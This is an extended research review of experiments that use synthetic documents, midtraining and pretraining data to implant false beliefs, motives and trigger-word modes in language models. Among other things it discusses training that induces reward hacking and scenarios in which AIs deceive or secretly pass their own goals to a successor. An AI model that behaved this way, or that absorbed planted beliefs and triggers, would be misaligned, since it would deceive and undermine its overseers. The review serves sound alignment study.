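Training a separate model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its system prompt. They wrote documents about thousands of false claims and trained the model on each document with its claim in the slot. They then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training, and counted a success only when it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source in its answer or reasoning.

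On simple questions, the success rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. On questions about a claim's implications, and on rough estimates that depended on the claim, the model did nearly as well as models trained on that claim alone, except for events after its training data ended. It had no information about those events, so it tended to accept the prompt as true.

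The difference showed when a simulated user asked whether the model was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model with the claim in its prompt abandoned it more often than models trained on that claim alone. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. Presumably, training on the claim had changed what those models knew about the subject, whereas the prompted model still had its original knowledge, which conflicted with the claim.

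Some of the firmness of an implanted belief may instead come from a general loss of scepticism. Sutradhar and Roger also asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. Models trained on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of it. Experimenters should test for this loss before treating firmness as a sign of depth.

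They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the prompt-conditioned model using the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations push the model towards. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones. The result may not carry over to stronger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claims about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on them without citing its prompt at most 20 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow the prompt.

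### Whether the model is only playing along

A supporter of the selection view could say that document training may have led every model in this section to play a character from the invented world, while leaving its original knowledge intact. A base model can already write as a character who thinks the earth is flat.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that when a model deceives someone after being told to play a deceiver, it is unclear whether it intends to deceive or is following instructions in a fictional setting. They argue that finetuned models raise much the same difficulty, because researchers still have to infer what the model believes and wants. They suggest changing the situation to see how the behaviour responds. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have a plan to mislead its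 owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second, simpler explanation becomes more plausible.

Slocum and colleagues compared document-trained models with an untrained model that they told to pretend a false claim was true. The pretending model gave the false answer to direct questions, much as the trained models did, but largely stopped when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. For most kinds of claim, the pretending model abandoned the false answer far more often than the trained models, which kept giving it even though this defeated their aim of avoiding harm. A model that is only pretending should stop when the pretence would hurt someone, so this is fairly good evidence that the trained models were not pretending, at least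 for plausible claims.

They also trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the false claim, said it was false, and told the model to act as though it were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They argue that the training affected a role the model was already playing and left its ordinary, truthful way of answering unchanged. This resembles inoculation prompting and suggests that what a model learns can depend on which character it treats as the speaker.

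The more mundane explanation of inoculation prompting also applies here, because a model that already follows the instruction to pretend has little left to learn. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims but not in the others. That could be because documents evoke a role less effectively than conversations do, or because a model trained to obey system prompts has more left to learn when the instruction is in a document.

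None of this fully answers the objection. The team found that their strict probe relied partly on features that are active for hypothetical scenarios, so the network may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. The probe also relied on how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, so it may have been detecting the documents' style rather than doubt about their contents. A more capable model might also be better at hiding its disbelief, although in these experiments larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

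There may be no yes or no answer to whether a model believes an implanted claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates the work of Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that researchers can check. The model with the false law of gravity fits this description. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it, so it may not have had a single real belief about the law.

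### From a belief to a behaviour

Even a deep belief can leave a model's aims unchanged. The navigation assistant that was wrong about the bridge is one example, and another is the model that set a smart oven to 450°F while still trying to help someone bake a cake. Højmark and colleagues relied on this when they implanted opposite beliefs about what graders reward, because the beliefs could reveal only a motive the model already had.

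Documents can also change behaviour more directly, by describing how a particular character acts. In the classic experiment, from 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that a character called Pangolin answers in German, and the model then answered in German when prompted to act as Pangolin. The test prompt did not mention German, so the model had to connect the name with what it had read in training, apply it to the part it was playing, and use a language it already knew. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant information is in the weights and not in the prompt.

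Hu, Wright and colleagues report similar preliminary results for a more consequential behaviour in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could make it either more or less common. What a model reads about an assistant can therefore change how it behaves as that assistant.

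This makes implanted beliefs more relevant to the dispute about values, but a model can act out a description without having the matching motive. If Pangolin valued German, it would presumably have some reason to use it even when doing so had a downside, for instance with a user who reads only English and urgently needs help. Answering ordinary questions in German doesn't show whether it would use German in that case. The breadth of the change also matters. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, although it still affected a test of gender bias. Those outlooks are also common in pretraining text, so training could have drawn on characters who already held them.

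Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts and that some uses would require beliefs about what should be done. Documents can state rules as easily as facts, as with the invented shipping charter that Baines and colleagues taught their models. But a model can believe that a charter forbids something, and reason correctly about what follows from the ban, without being inclined to obey it.

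## Instilling motives that pretraining does not supply

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can make a model inclined to follow a rule as well as teach it that the rule exists. They invented a shipping office in which an AI clerk decides which crew gets each trading run. The clerk might care about following the office's charter or about keeping costs down. The researchers taught models about one of these motives through documents, trained them on decisions that fitted both, and checked which motive the models acted on when the two conflicted.

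### The dispatch task

The Charter is a procedure for assigning runs to crews, and money plays no part in it. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill rating is at least as high as the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run then goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. The rival motive, Coin, is to maximise profit. Because the payment for each run is fixed, this means choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

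In one training example, a run has a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5 and the other four crews have ratings of 2 or 3, so under the Charter the run goes to Kest. Kest is also the cheapest crew, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest. The demonstration is ambiguous because Kest is the correct answer whether the motive is to follow the Charter or to minimise cost. The experimenters can create a conflict by raising Kest's price above 510 coins. In their conflict tests, the crew chosen under the Charter cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

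In midtraining, which adjusted all the weights, one version of the base model trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control version on the same amount of unrelated text. All three then trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. Finally, they trained with LoRA on 8,192 dispatch decisions, where each answer named the chosen crew without giving a reason.

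The documents imitated office paperwork, such as memos, logbooks and incident reports. About half worked through particular cases, and the rest only discussed the practice. A language model that had not been shown either rule planned the titles, audiences and formats. The researchers used the same plan for both sets of documents, so the sets differed mainly in the motive they described.

### How 164 examples changed the outcome

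The largest model in the study, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The table shows how often it chose the Charter's crew and how often it chose the cheapest crew when the two differed. In the remaining cases it named another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous demonstrations only (Charter / Coin) | 2% of demonstrations favour Charter | 2% of demonstrations favour Coin |
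|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 92% / 5% | 13% / 82% |
| Unrelated (control) | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 5% / 92% |
| Coin | 5% / 92% | 38% / 46% | 0% / 62% |

When all the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model acted on. The Charter-trained model chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time and the Coin-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, although both had trained on the same decisions.

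Before the demonstrations, the Charter-trained model chose the Charter's crew only 33 per cent of the time, and about half of its answers were unreadable or named a crew that neither motive favoured. Some of the later rise must therefore come from learning to do the task at all. But the same demonstrations raised the Charter-trained model's rate by 57 points and the control model's by only 21, from 16 to 37 per cent. The documents had apparently prepared the Charter-trained model to interpret the demonstrated decisions as examples of following the Charter.

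Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with decisions that favoured the rival motive. The Charter-trained model's Charter rate fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and the Coin-trained model's Coin rate fell from 92 to 46 per cent. They describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but the Coin-trained model still chose Coin slightly more often than Charter. Increasing Charter midtraining from 190 million to a billion tokens gave little protection, as the Charter rate after the 164 Coin examples was still only 17 per cent.

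The other 8,028 demonstrations help explain why so few examples can outweigh so much midtraining, which the researchers find surprising. Each of them showed a clerk choosing the cheapest crew, so they trained the rival motive too and gave the model plenty of practice at working out which crew was cheapest. The 164 examples only had to show which of two practised rules to follow. The control model supports this explanation. It had no Charter documents, yet with 164 examples favouring the Charter it chose the Charter's crew 77 per cent of the time. It probably learned most of the procedure from the ambiguous decisions and learned from the 164 examples not to choose by price.

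The selection view should also predict the reversal, because if each clear example doubles the odds, 20 are enough to cancel odds of a million to one. The view that post-training builds values would predict much the same, since it holds that later examples matter most. So the result counts against relying on midtraining alone to make a model safe, but it does little to distinguish the two views.

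### Whether models start out favouring profit

The Charter rate fell by 77 points and the Coin rate by only 46. Pretraining may have already inclined the model towards profit, which would make Coin harder to dislodge and easier to restore. Baines and colleagues expect such a prior. In an early version of the task, the Charter left some ties unresolved, and models settled them by picking the cheapest remaining crew. The control model also leaned towards Coin after ambiguous demonstrations, by 55 per cent to 37.

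The evidence for this reading is weak, though. The researchers set the price ranges so that the control model would choose roughly evenly, so its lean partly reflects their settings. In the control row of the table, the 164 examples multiplied the odds of the favoured motive by about 12 or 13 whichever motive they favoured, so neither was obviously easier to teach. The asymmetry is also missing from Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, where the Charter rate fell from 75 to 5 per cent and the Coin rate from 84 to 17 per cent.

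Most cells in the table also come from a single training run. Four Gemma 27B controls, trained on different amounts of unrelated text and then on identical ambiguous demonstrations, chose the Charter's crew 40, 32, 26 and 43 per cent of the time, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. The Coin-trained GLM model may have had problems of its own, since 38 per cent of its answers were unreadable after it trained on 164 further Coin examples.

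Another test varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. After purely ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter-trained model kept choosing the Charter's crew as the price gap grew. After the 164 Coin examples, it chose that crew much less often when the gap was larger. The model may still have given the Charter some weight and traded it off against cost, or it may simply have made more mistakes about which crew was cheapest when the prices were close.

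### Rules that the demonstrations left out

If training on a few of a character's habits selects the whole character, the model should also acquire the habits training didn't show. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the Charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, out of the demonstrations, though the documents still covered both. This time every demonstration clearly favoured the Charter.

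On the five demonstrated clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew 98 per cent of the time, whether or not it had trained on Charter documents. On the two undemonstrated clauses, it did so 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without them. Gemma 27B did so on those two clauses 37 per cent of the time with the documents and 26 per cent without them. Even with the documents, the models extended the motive to new rules about half the time at best.

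Even this may depend on examples. In a further test, the researchers replaced the documents that worked through cases of the two missing clauses with the same amount of general discussion. The advantage over the control shrank in both models. The paper reports that it was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether each number is the share lost or the share remaining.

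A test on Gemma 12B removed the worked cases for every clause, then used ambiguous demonstrations. The Charter rate was 22 per cent for the control, 65 per cent with the usual documents and 37 per cent with general discussion alone. Removing the worked cases barely changed the Coin rate, which was 81 per cent with them and 79 per cent without. A supporter of the selection view could say that a description is enough to bring out a familiar motive, while a less familiar one needs examples. However, Coin is a single comparison of prices, whereas the Charter has seven clauses, so the difference may only show that a long procedure is harder to learn from a description. The control also chose Coin 69 per cent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

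Baines and colleagues got an odder result in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, which their documents described as the successor to the real Python 3. They taught four of its rules through both documents and demonstrations, including that every line ends with two semicolons and that lists are numbered from 1. Four more rules appeared only in the documents. One was that a negative index removes an item, so item −1 of "boa" gives "oa". Another was that programmers must write AND in capitals.

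The researchers then tested each rule on problems designed to require it. This table gives the results for the models whose midtraining increased in proportion to their size.

| Model | Rules in the demonstrations: before, after 256 and after 1,024 examples | Rules only in the documents: before, after 256 and after 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16%, 81%, 83% | 48%, 25%, 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39%, 91%, 88% | 60%, 59%, 24% |
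| GLM-4.5-Air | 76%, 90%, 91% | 75%, 68%, 50% |

Finetuning on Python 4 programs generally made the models use the language's undemonstrated rules less. The decline wasn't uniform, and GLM's use of one of these rules, which requires underscores in large numbers, ended slightly higher than it began. But the decline was strong enough to count against the idea that the demonstrations were selecting a Python 4 programmer who knew the whole language. Each correct program should have made that character more probable, which would have increased the models' use of the undemonstrated rules.

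A defender of selection could argue that the examples may have suggested a programmer who avoids the four missing rules, because the researchers chose demonstration programs that didn't use them. The models often behaved like such a programmer. They solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but nearly always by working around those rules, for instance with nested lists in place of the built-in matrix multiplication. A fairer test would include demonstrations in which a programmer had no occasion to use the missing rules, and would check that the programs didn't look unusual without them.

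### Different training, prompts and questions

The effect of the Charter documents also depends on the training method used afterwards. To study reinforcement learning, the team needed a model that could already reason, so they added the weight changes from midtraining to the public assistant version of Gemma 4 26B. After supervised training on ambiguous decisions, this model chose the Charter's crew 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of decision, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percentage points and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

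Before any dispatch training, the Charter version of this model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's (32 per cent versus 26 per cent), so reinforcement learning may have amplified that tendency. The models in this comparison are also less closely matched than in the earlier ones, because the control had 50 million tokens of midtraining and the Charter model had 190 million.

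A version that reasoned before answering followed the Charter somewhat better than its control, and lost a little of that lead during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases that appeared only in the Charter documents, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

These changes barely showed in conversation. The team compared the GLM model that followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time with the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time. The two did about equally well on a quiz about the clauses and were equally likely to recite the criteria when asked how they would choose a crew. They also gave similar answers to everyday questions, such as whether a supplier who is owed the next order under a fairness policy should get it when a rival is cheaper.

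Two smaller tests are harder to explain if training selects a character. If the Charter clerk were a character the model had learned, a hint should elicit it, much as the name Pangolin elicited German. Baines and colleagues reminded the Charter-trained Gemma 27B models that they were AI dispatchers and, in another version, told them to follow the Charter, which the prompt mentioned by name. Neither reminder made a significant difference; only writing out the rules in the prompt did.

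They also changed the demonstrations so that in some, the clerk signed off by saying it had acted under the Charter. This is very strong evidence about who is speaking, but the sign-offs had no strong effect on Gemma 12B, although its Charter rate of 65 per cent left plenty of room for one. Perhaps the model learned the sign-off as formatting, separate from the decision.

The control models, which saw no Charter documents, provide the clearest support for construction. After 8,192 clear demonstrations, they followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so post-training had built a procedure that pretraining did not supply. The procedure was narrow, since the models scored only 19 per cent on the clauses missing from the demonstrations, and a procedure for assigning ships' crews falls short of a value that guides choices across situations. Testing whether it was becoming such a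 value would require watching the model act in other settings, such as sharing out hospital shifts. The researchers asked about such settings only in conversation, which had already proved a poor guide to the model's decisions.

Recombination explains most of these results. The documents gave the model facts about the Charter and some practice in applying it, and the demonstrations connected both to choosing a crew. That connection was less reliable when the practice was missing. But this explanation came after the results, and it would have been just as easy to give if the hints had worked.

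### Attaching old behaviour to a new word

Another way to introduce something new is to invent a word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added one new token to a model's vocabulary to name a special mode. In their documents, AI systems may behave badly in this mode so that researchers can study them, but behave normally outside it. The token started with no associations, so the model could learn its meaning only from the documents.

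The team wanted to contain the effects of harmful training. They midtrained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of replay data, then taught it to hold conversations. Next, they finetuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt saying that the model was in the special mode. This is inoculation prompting, except that the prompt uses an invented word instead of an ordinary request for bad advice.

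When tested without the word, the model gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same system prompts but no special midtraining. On other tests of misconduct, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Harmless features of the finetuning data, such as answering in German or in the style of Shakespeare, still carried over.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested three control sets of documents, which said that the mode made no difference to behaviour, or that it made the model relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. These reduced dangerous advice by about 9 points on average, compared with 32 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On the other tests of misconduct, they reduced it by 13 points, compared with 20. Much of the benefit on these other tests therefore seems to come from having a separate mode at all, and less from what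 the documents said about it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, the control documents did not stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

Familiar words could also trigger the behaviour associated with the invented word. When the team replaced the invented word in the prompt with "quarantine", dangerous advice rose from 21 to 51 per cent. "Sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38 and 43 per cent. None of these words had such an effect before the harmful finetuning. The model had apparently built the meaning of the invented word from familiar concepts, which is a good illustration of recombination. The illustration would be better if the team had also tried a word with an unrelated meaning in the same sentence, because the phrase "in … mode" itself resembled the training prompts.

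Nothing in this experiment required a new motive. Every base model's pretraining text includes bad advice, and the invented word only determined when the model gave it. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit for the harmless behaviors, since the model probably knew German and Shakespeare already and finetuning may only have had to select them. Their comparison model lacked both the documents and the new token, and a model with only the token would have shown how much the token contributed by itself. The method worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and only partly on a 550-billion-parameter one, so the figures from the model they had tuned it for may overstate how well it works.

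### Documents about familiar virtues

Developers mostly want to use midtraining for values that people already hold. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report from June 2026, describes trying this on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of good traits, generated documents about a Gemini that has them, and then finetuned the model on conversations in which an assistant shows them. The conversations were single exchanges about difficult personal advice. The team deliberately tested the model in different situations, including playing a therapist to a client with worsening delusions and working as an agent under pressure to break rules.

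Finetuning on conversations improved results on every alignment test, and midtraining improved most of them, often adding to finetuning's effect. Midtraining was much better than finetuning at getting the model to name the traits when asked for important values. But early versions could name the traits before they reliably acted on them. Together with the GLM models that endorsed a charter they no longer followed, this suggests that documents teach a model what its values are supposed to be more easily than they change its choices.

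One of the team's mistakes is better evidence of how values form. To teach the model to act on its own initiative when appropriate, they wrote examples in which an assistant asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking users to clarify everything, including "What is 1+1?". If the examples had selected a sensible assistant, it would have answered "2". The model seems instead to have learned an indiscriminate habit from what the examples had in common, as the construction view would suggest.

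Google DeepMind was looking for a method that worked, so its study provides little evidence about where the traits came from. The traits were all familiar, no rival motive explained the same conversations equally well, and the team didn't test most of its design choices separately. Training a control model on the same kind of documents, but about an irrelevant trait, would have helped show whether the content mattered.

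Baines and colleagues provide a stricter test of familiar values in their reproduction of an experiment by Li and colleagues. The documents connect a liking for cream cheese either with affordability or with America. Finetuning then teaches the model to prefer cream cheese, and the question is whether it comes to care about the associated value more generally. If *T* is how strongly the model favours that value, the test is whether

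*T*(documents and finetuning) − *T*(finetuning only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither) > 0

A positive result means that the documents and the finetuning together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This matters because documents praising America may make a model more patriotic even without the cheese finetuning. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. No model showed a large effect for both values. So even when a value appears thousands of times in every base model's pretraining data, ambiguous demonstrations bring out the documented motive only some of the time.

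### The difficulty of finding a new motive

None of these studies used a motive that was wholly absent from pretraining. Baines and colleagues tried to keep the dispatch world free of existing associations, but say that this is difficult to do fully. The names, places and exact procedure were new, but they based the Charter loosely on egalitarian principles, and the idea that whoever has had the least work should get the next job is common in human writing. Profit-seeking is even more familiar.

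Other researchers have settled for an uncommon value. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* uses animal welfare, partly because neither pretraining data nor ordinary finetuning concentrates on it, which makes changes easier to detect. But any large collection of text includes arguments for vegetarianism and novels about beloved horses, so a base model has plenty of compassionate characters to draw on.

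It may be impossible to do much better with documents, because a document has to describe the motive in words the model understands. An experimenter could choose an arbitrary motive that hardly any fictional character has, such as a preference for crews whose names have an even number of letters. But that is barely a value, since it gives no guidance when someone asks for a reference or confesses to a mistake. The more situations a motive applies to, and the more sense it makes in them, the more likely somebody has already written about a person who has it.

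A more practical option is to vary how familiar a motive is while keeping its complexity fixed. The researchers could keep the Charter's clauses but reverse its order of precedence, so that the busiest crew gets the next run. If models needed many more demonstrations to learn the reversed version, the reason couldn't be its complexity, but it might be its unfairness, which conflicts with pretraining much as the false law of gravity did. A third version that ranked crews by something neutral, such as registry number, could help separate unfamiliarity from conflict if the researchers added enough neutral tie-breaks to make it equally long.

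Researchers also need to check the base model instead of relying on their own sense of what is unusual. One way is to train an invented word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes freezing a pretrained model and training only the numbers that represent a new word, starting from a copy of those for "thing". Since the rest of the network can't change, the word can only bring out behaviour the network could already produce. If a trained word made a base model follow all seven clauses of the Charter consistently, the Charter would be a poor example of a new motive.

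If they couldn't, that would be weaker evidence of novelty, because the training might have failed to find a representation that exists. They would need to show that the same method works for a familiar motive with equally complicated rules. A success would also need careful interpretation, since the representation of one word typically consists of thousands of numbers and could hold part of the procedure. Training the word on some clauses and testing it on the others would show how much the frozen model contributed.

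## Changing the pretraining while holding later training fixed

Researchers can also test what pretraining contributes by giving the same later training to models with different pretraining. If the models end up with different values, the difference must come from something that was already true of them before the later training.

Suppose a developer finetunes two base models on the same 5,000 honest answers, and afterwards one reports its own programming mistakes while the other hides them. The choice of base model clearly mattered, but the same examples may simply have had a different effect on each network, so it helps to test both models before the training as well. If their honesty scores are *a* and *b* before training and *a′* and *b′* afterwards, the share of the original gap that survives is

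(*a′* − *b′*)/(*a* − *b*)

A share near 1 suggests the models kept a difference they already had, and a share near 0 suggests the later training overrode it. If the models start equal and end up far apart, pretraining has affected what the later training produced but did not supply a value that anyone could have measured beforehand.

The later training also has to be relevant to the value being studied. If two models differed in honesty after pretraining, finetuning both on arithmetic would presumably preserve the difference, which would show only that arithmetic problems don't teach honesty.

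### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

The easiest way to vary the pretraining is to use models from different developers. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models, which score answers during preference training. A developer usually makes a reward model by training an existing language model on people's comparisons between answers, so the reward model might inherit values from that language model.

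The researchers took ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, and gave each one prompts that asked, in 54 different wordings, for the best or worst thing ever in one word. They then ranked possible answers by the models' scores, using word lists that psychologists had compiled. Some words concerned agency, meaning a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question.

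Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, but the difference was larger for Gemma. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. A second word list, covering moral concerns, gave less clear results. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the families differed in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so that difference may have little to do with values.

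The ten reward models came from several developers, who didn't all use the same training data. To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that two small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained.

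They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions, using the same comparisons and settings. That starting point makes the result harder to interpret, because Google's and Meta's post-training could have produced some of the initial gap. The check on the pretrained versions shows that a gap existed before post-training, but not how much post-training added to it.

With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first and then held steady from about a third of the way through training. In runs on a larger dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. However, a reward model based on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Reward models that Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap between Llama and Gemma,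 but their method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its preferences too. Christian and colleagues describe a similar pattern found by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed language models through preference training. The gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

The 100,000 comparisons were general-purpose, and presumably few of them involved whether freedom matters more than love. The figure therefore reflects how rarely the data touched on this preference more than how hard it is to change a preference from pretraining. A more direct experiment would add comparisons between agency and communion and count how many it takes to close the gap. If 50 were enough, the inherited preference would appear to have survived because later training rarely addressed it.

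The training method may also have helped preserve the gap, because the team used LoRA, which tends to keep a model close to where it started. A one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is also very different from a choice between two values in a concrete case. So the results show that a preference can begin in pretraining and survive much later training, but they are weak evidence of how well it resists training meant to change it.

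### Crossing two base models with two sets of instructions

To tell whether the base model matters more than the later training, an experiment has to vary both. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, one of conversations and the other of questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. They finetuned each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

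They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74 per cent. If the second answer was higher, the irrelevant number had influenced the model. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human error.

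Each finetuned model therefore has a list of 32 scores. Two models' lists were more alike when the models shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. The average distance between lists was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. When the team grouped the models by instruction data instead, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28, close to what random grouping produced.

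Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main influence on these biases. It does seem to matter more than finetuning, but models with different bases were only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, so much of the variation must have come from elsewhere. Some of it was chance. When the team finetuned each base model on its original instructions and averaged the scores over three seeds, those scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own finetuned versions.

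Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true instead of by its logic. The results for this bias are more informative about the dispute than the overall result is. On one measure of it, the two base models scored 0.04 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. After each developer's own finetuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the team swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

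In this case, two models start out equal and end up far apart. Itzhak and colleagues apply the selection view to errors of judgement, arguing that pretraining creates a latent bias and finetuning reveals it. But the scores fit construction equally well. Finetuning may have created the bias in both models, with the starting weights determining its direction. The base models' behaviour doesn't show that the bias already existed, although they may have scored near zero only because they answered such questions almost at random. Researchers could check by giving the base models a few worked examples of the question format and testing them again. If OLMo and T5 then showed opposite biases before any finetuning, the case for a latent bias would be much stronger.

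T5 is also larger than OLMo and has a different architecture, so its pretraining text may not be the only reason it responded differently. The team repeated the analysis on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned on two sets of conversations. These models also grouped by base model. They were finetuned without LoRA, which the main experiment used, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation for the grouping. But Llama 2 and Mistral come from separate developers, so they too may differ in more than their pretraining text.

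### Adding and removing text about AI

Isolating the effect of the pretraining text requires pretraining the same network several times on different data, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but rejected as too expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 GPU hours per run. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and the versions differed in the text about AI that they were trained on.

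To measure the effect, the team used 4,174 scenarios that each offer an AI two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it its own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the team had language models write thousands of documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages, about AIs in similar situations. One set showed AIs choosing well and another showed them choosing badly. The remaining 1,503 scenarios had no documents written for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action when told in the prompt that it was an AI assistant.

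| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary writing about AI from the pretraining data reduced the models' bad choices, so that writing had apparently made their concept of an AI assistant worse. Adding good examples reduced bad choices much further, including in scenarios that no document covered. Adding bad examples had only a small effect, and none in those scenarios.

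Each scenario has only two options, so a model that guesses will choose badly half the time. The team presented the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first one would also score 50 per cent. The model with extra text about bad AIs scored 51 per cent, so it hadn't acquired a clear disposition to behave badly, and it may not even have understood many of the scenarios. The model with extra text about good AIs scored far from chance, and its result is the one that shows that pretraining affects what a model chooses.

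At this stage, though, "chooses" may be too strong. A base model completing text about an AI assistant is predicting what such an assistant would do, and the documents had described this. The result could reflect a belief about AIs in general, and it becomes more relevant to values only if it persists after the model has itself been trained as an assistant.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. They then tested the models with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one with extra text about good AIs did so 9 per cent of the time. This gap of 25 points is about 70 per cent of the 36-point gap before post-training, although the added system prompt makes the comparison inexact.

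However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, whereas the scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues point out this mismatch and use it to explain why the best model became slightly worse during post-training. The difference between the models lasted through later training that barely opposed it, which is the same weakness as in the reward-model experiments. Training on conversations that dealt directly with deception might have closed the gap.

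The model pretrained with extra text about bad AIs was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it made bad choices less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. This would be hard to explain if post-training only reweighted characters. The same examples should multiply the odds of a good character by about the same factor in both models, so the model that started with lower odds should still have lower odds afterwards.

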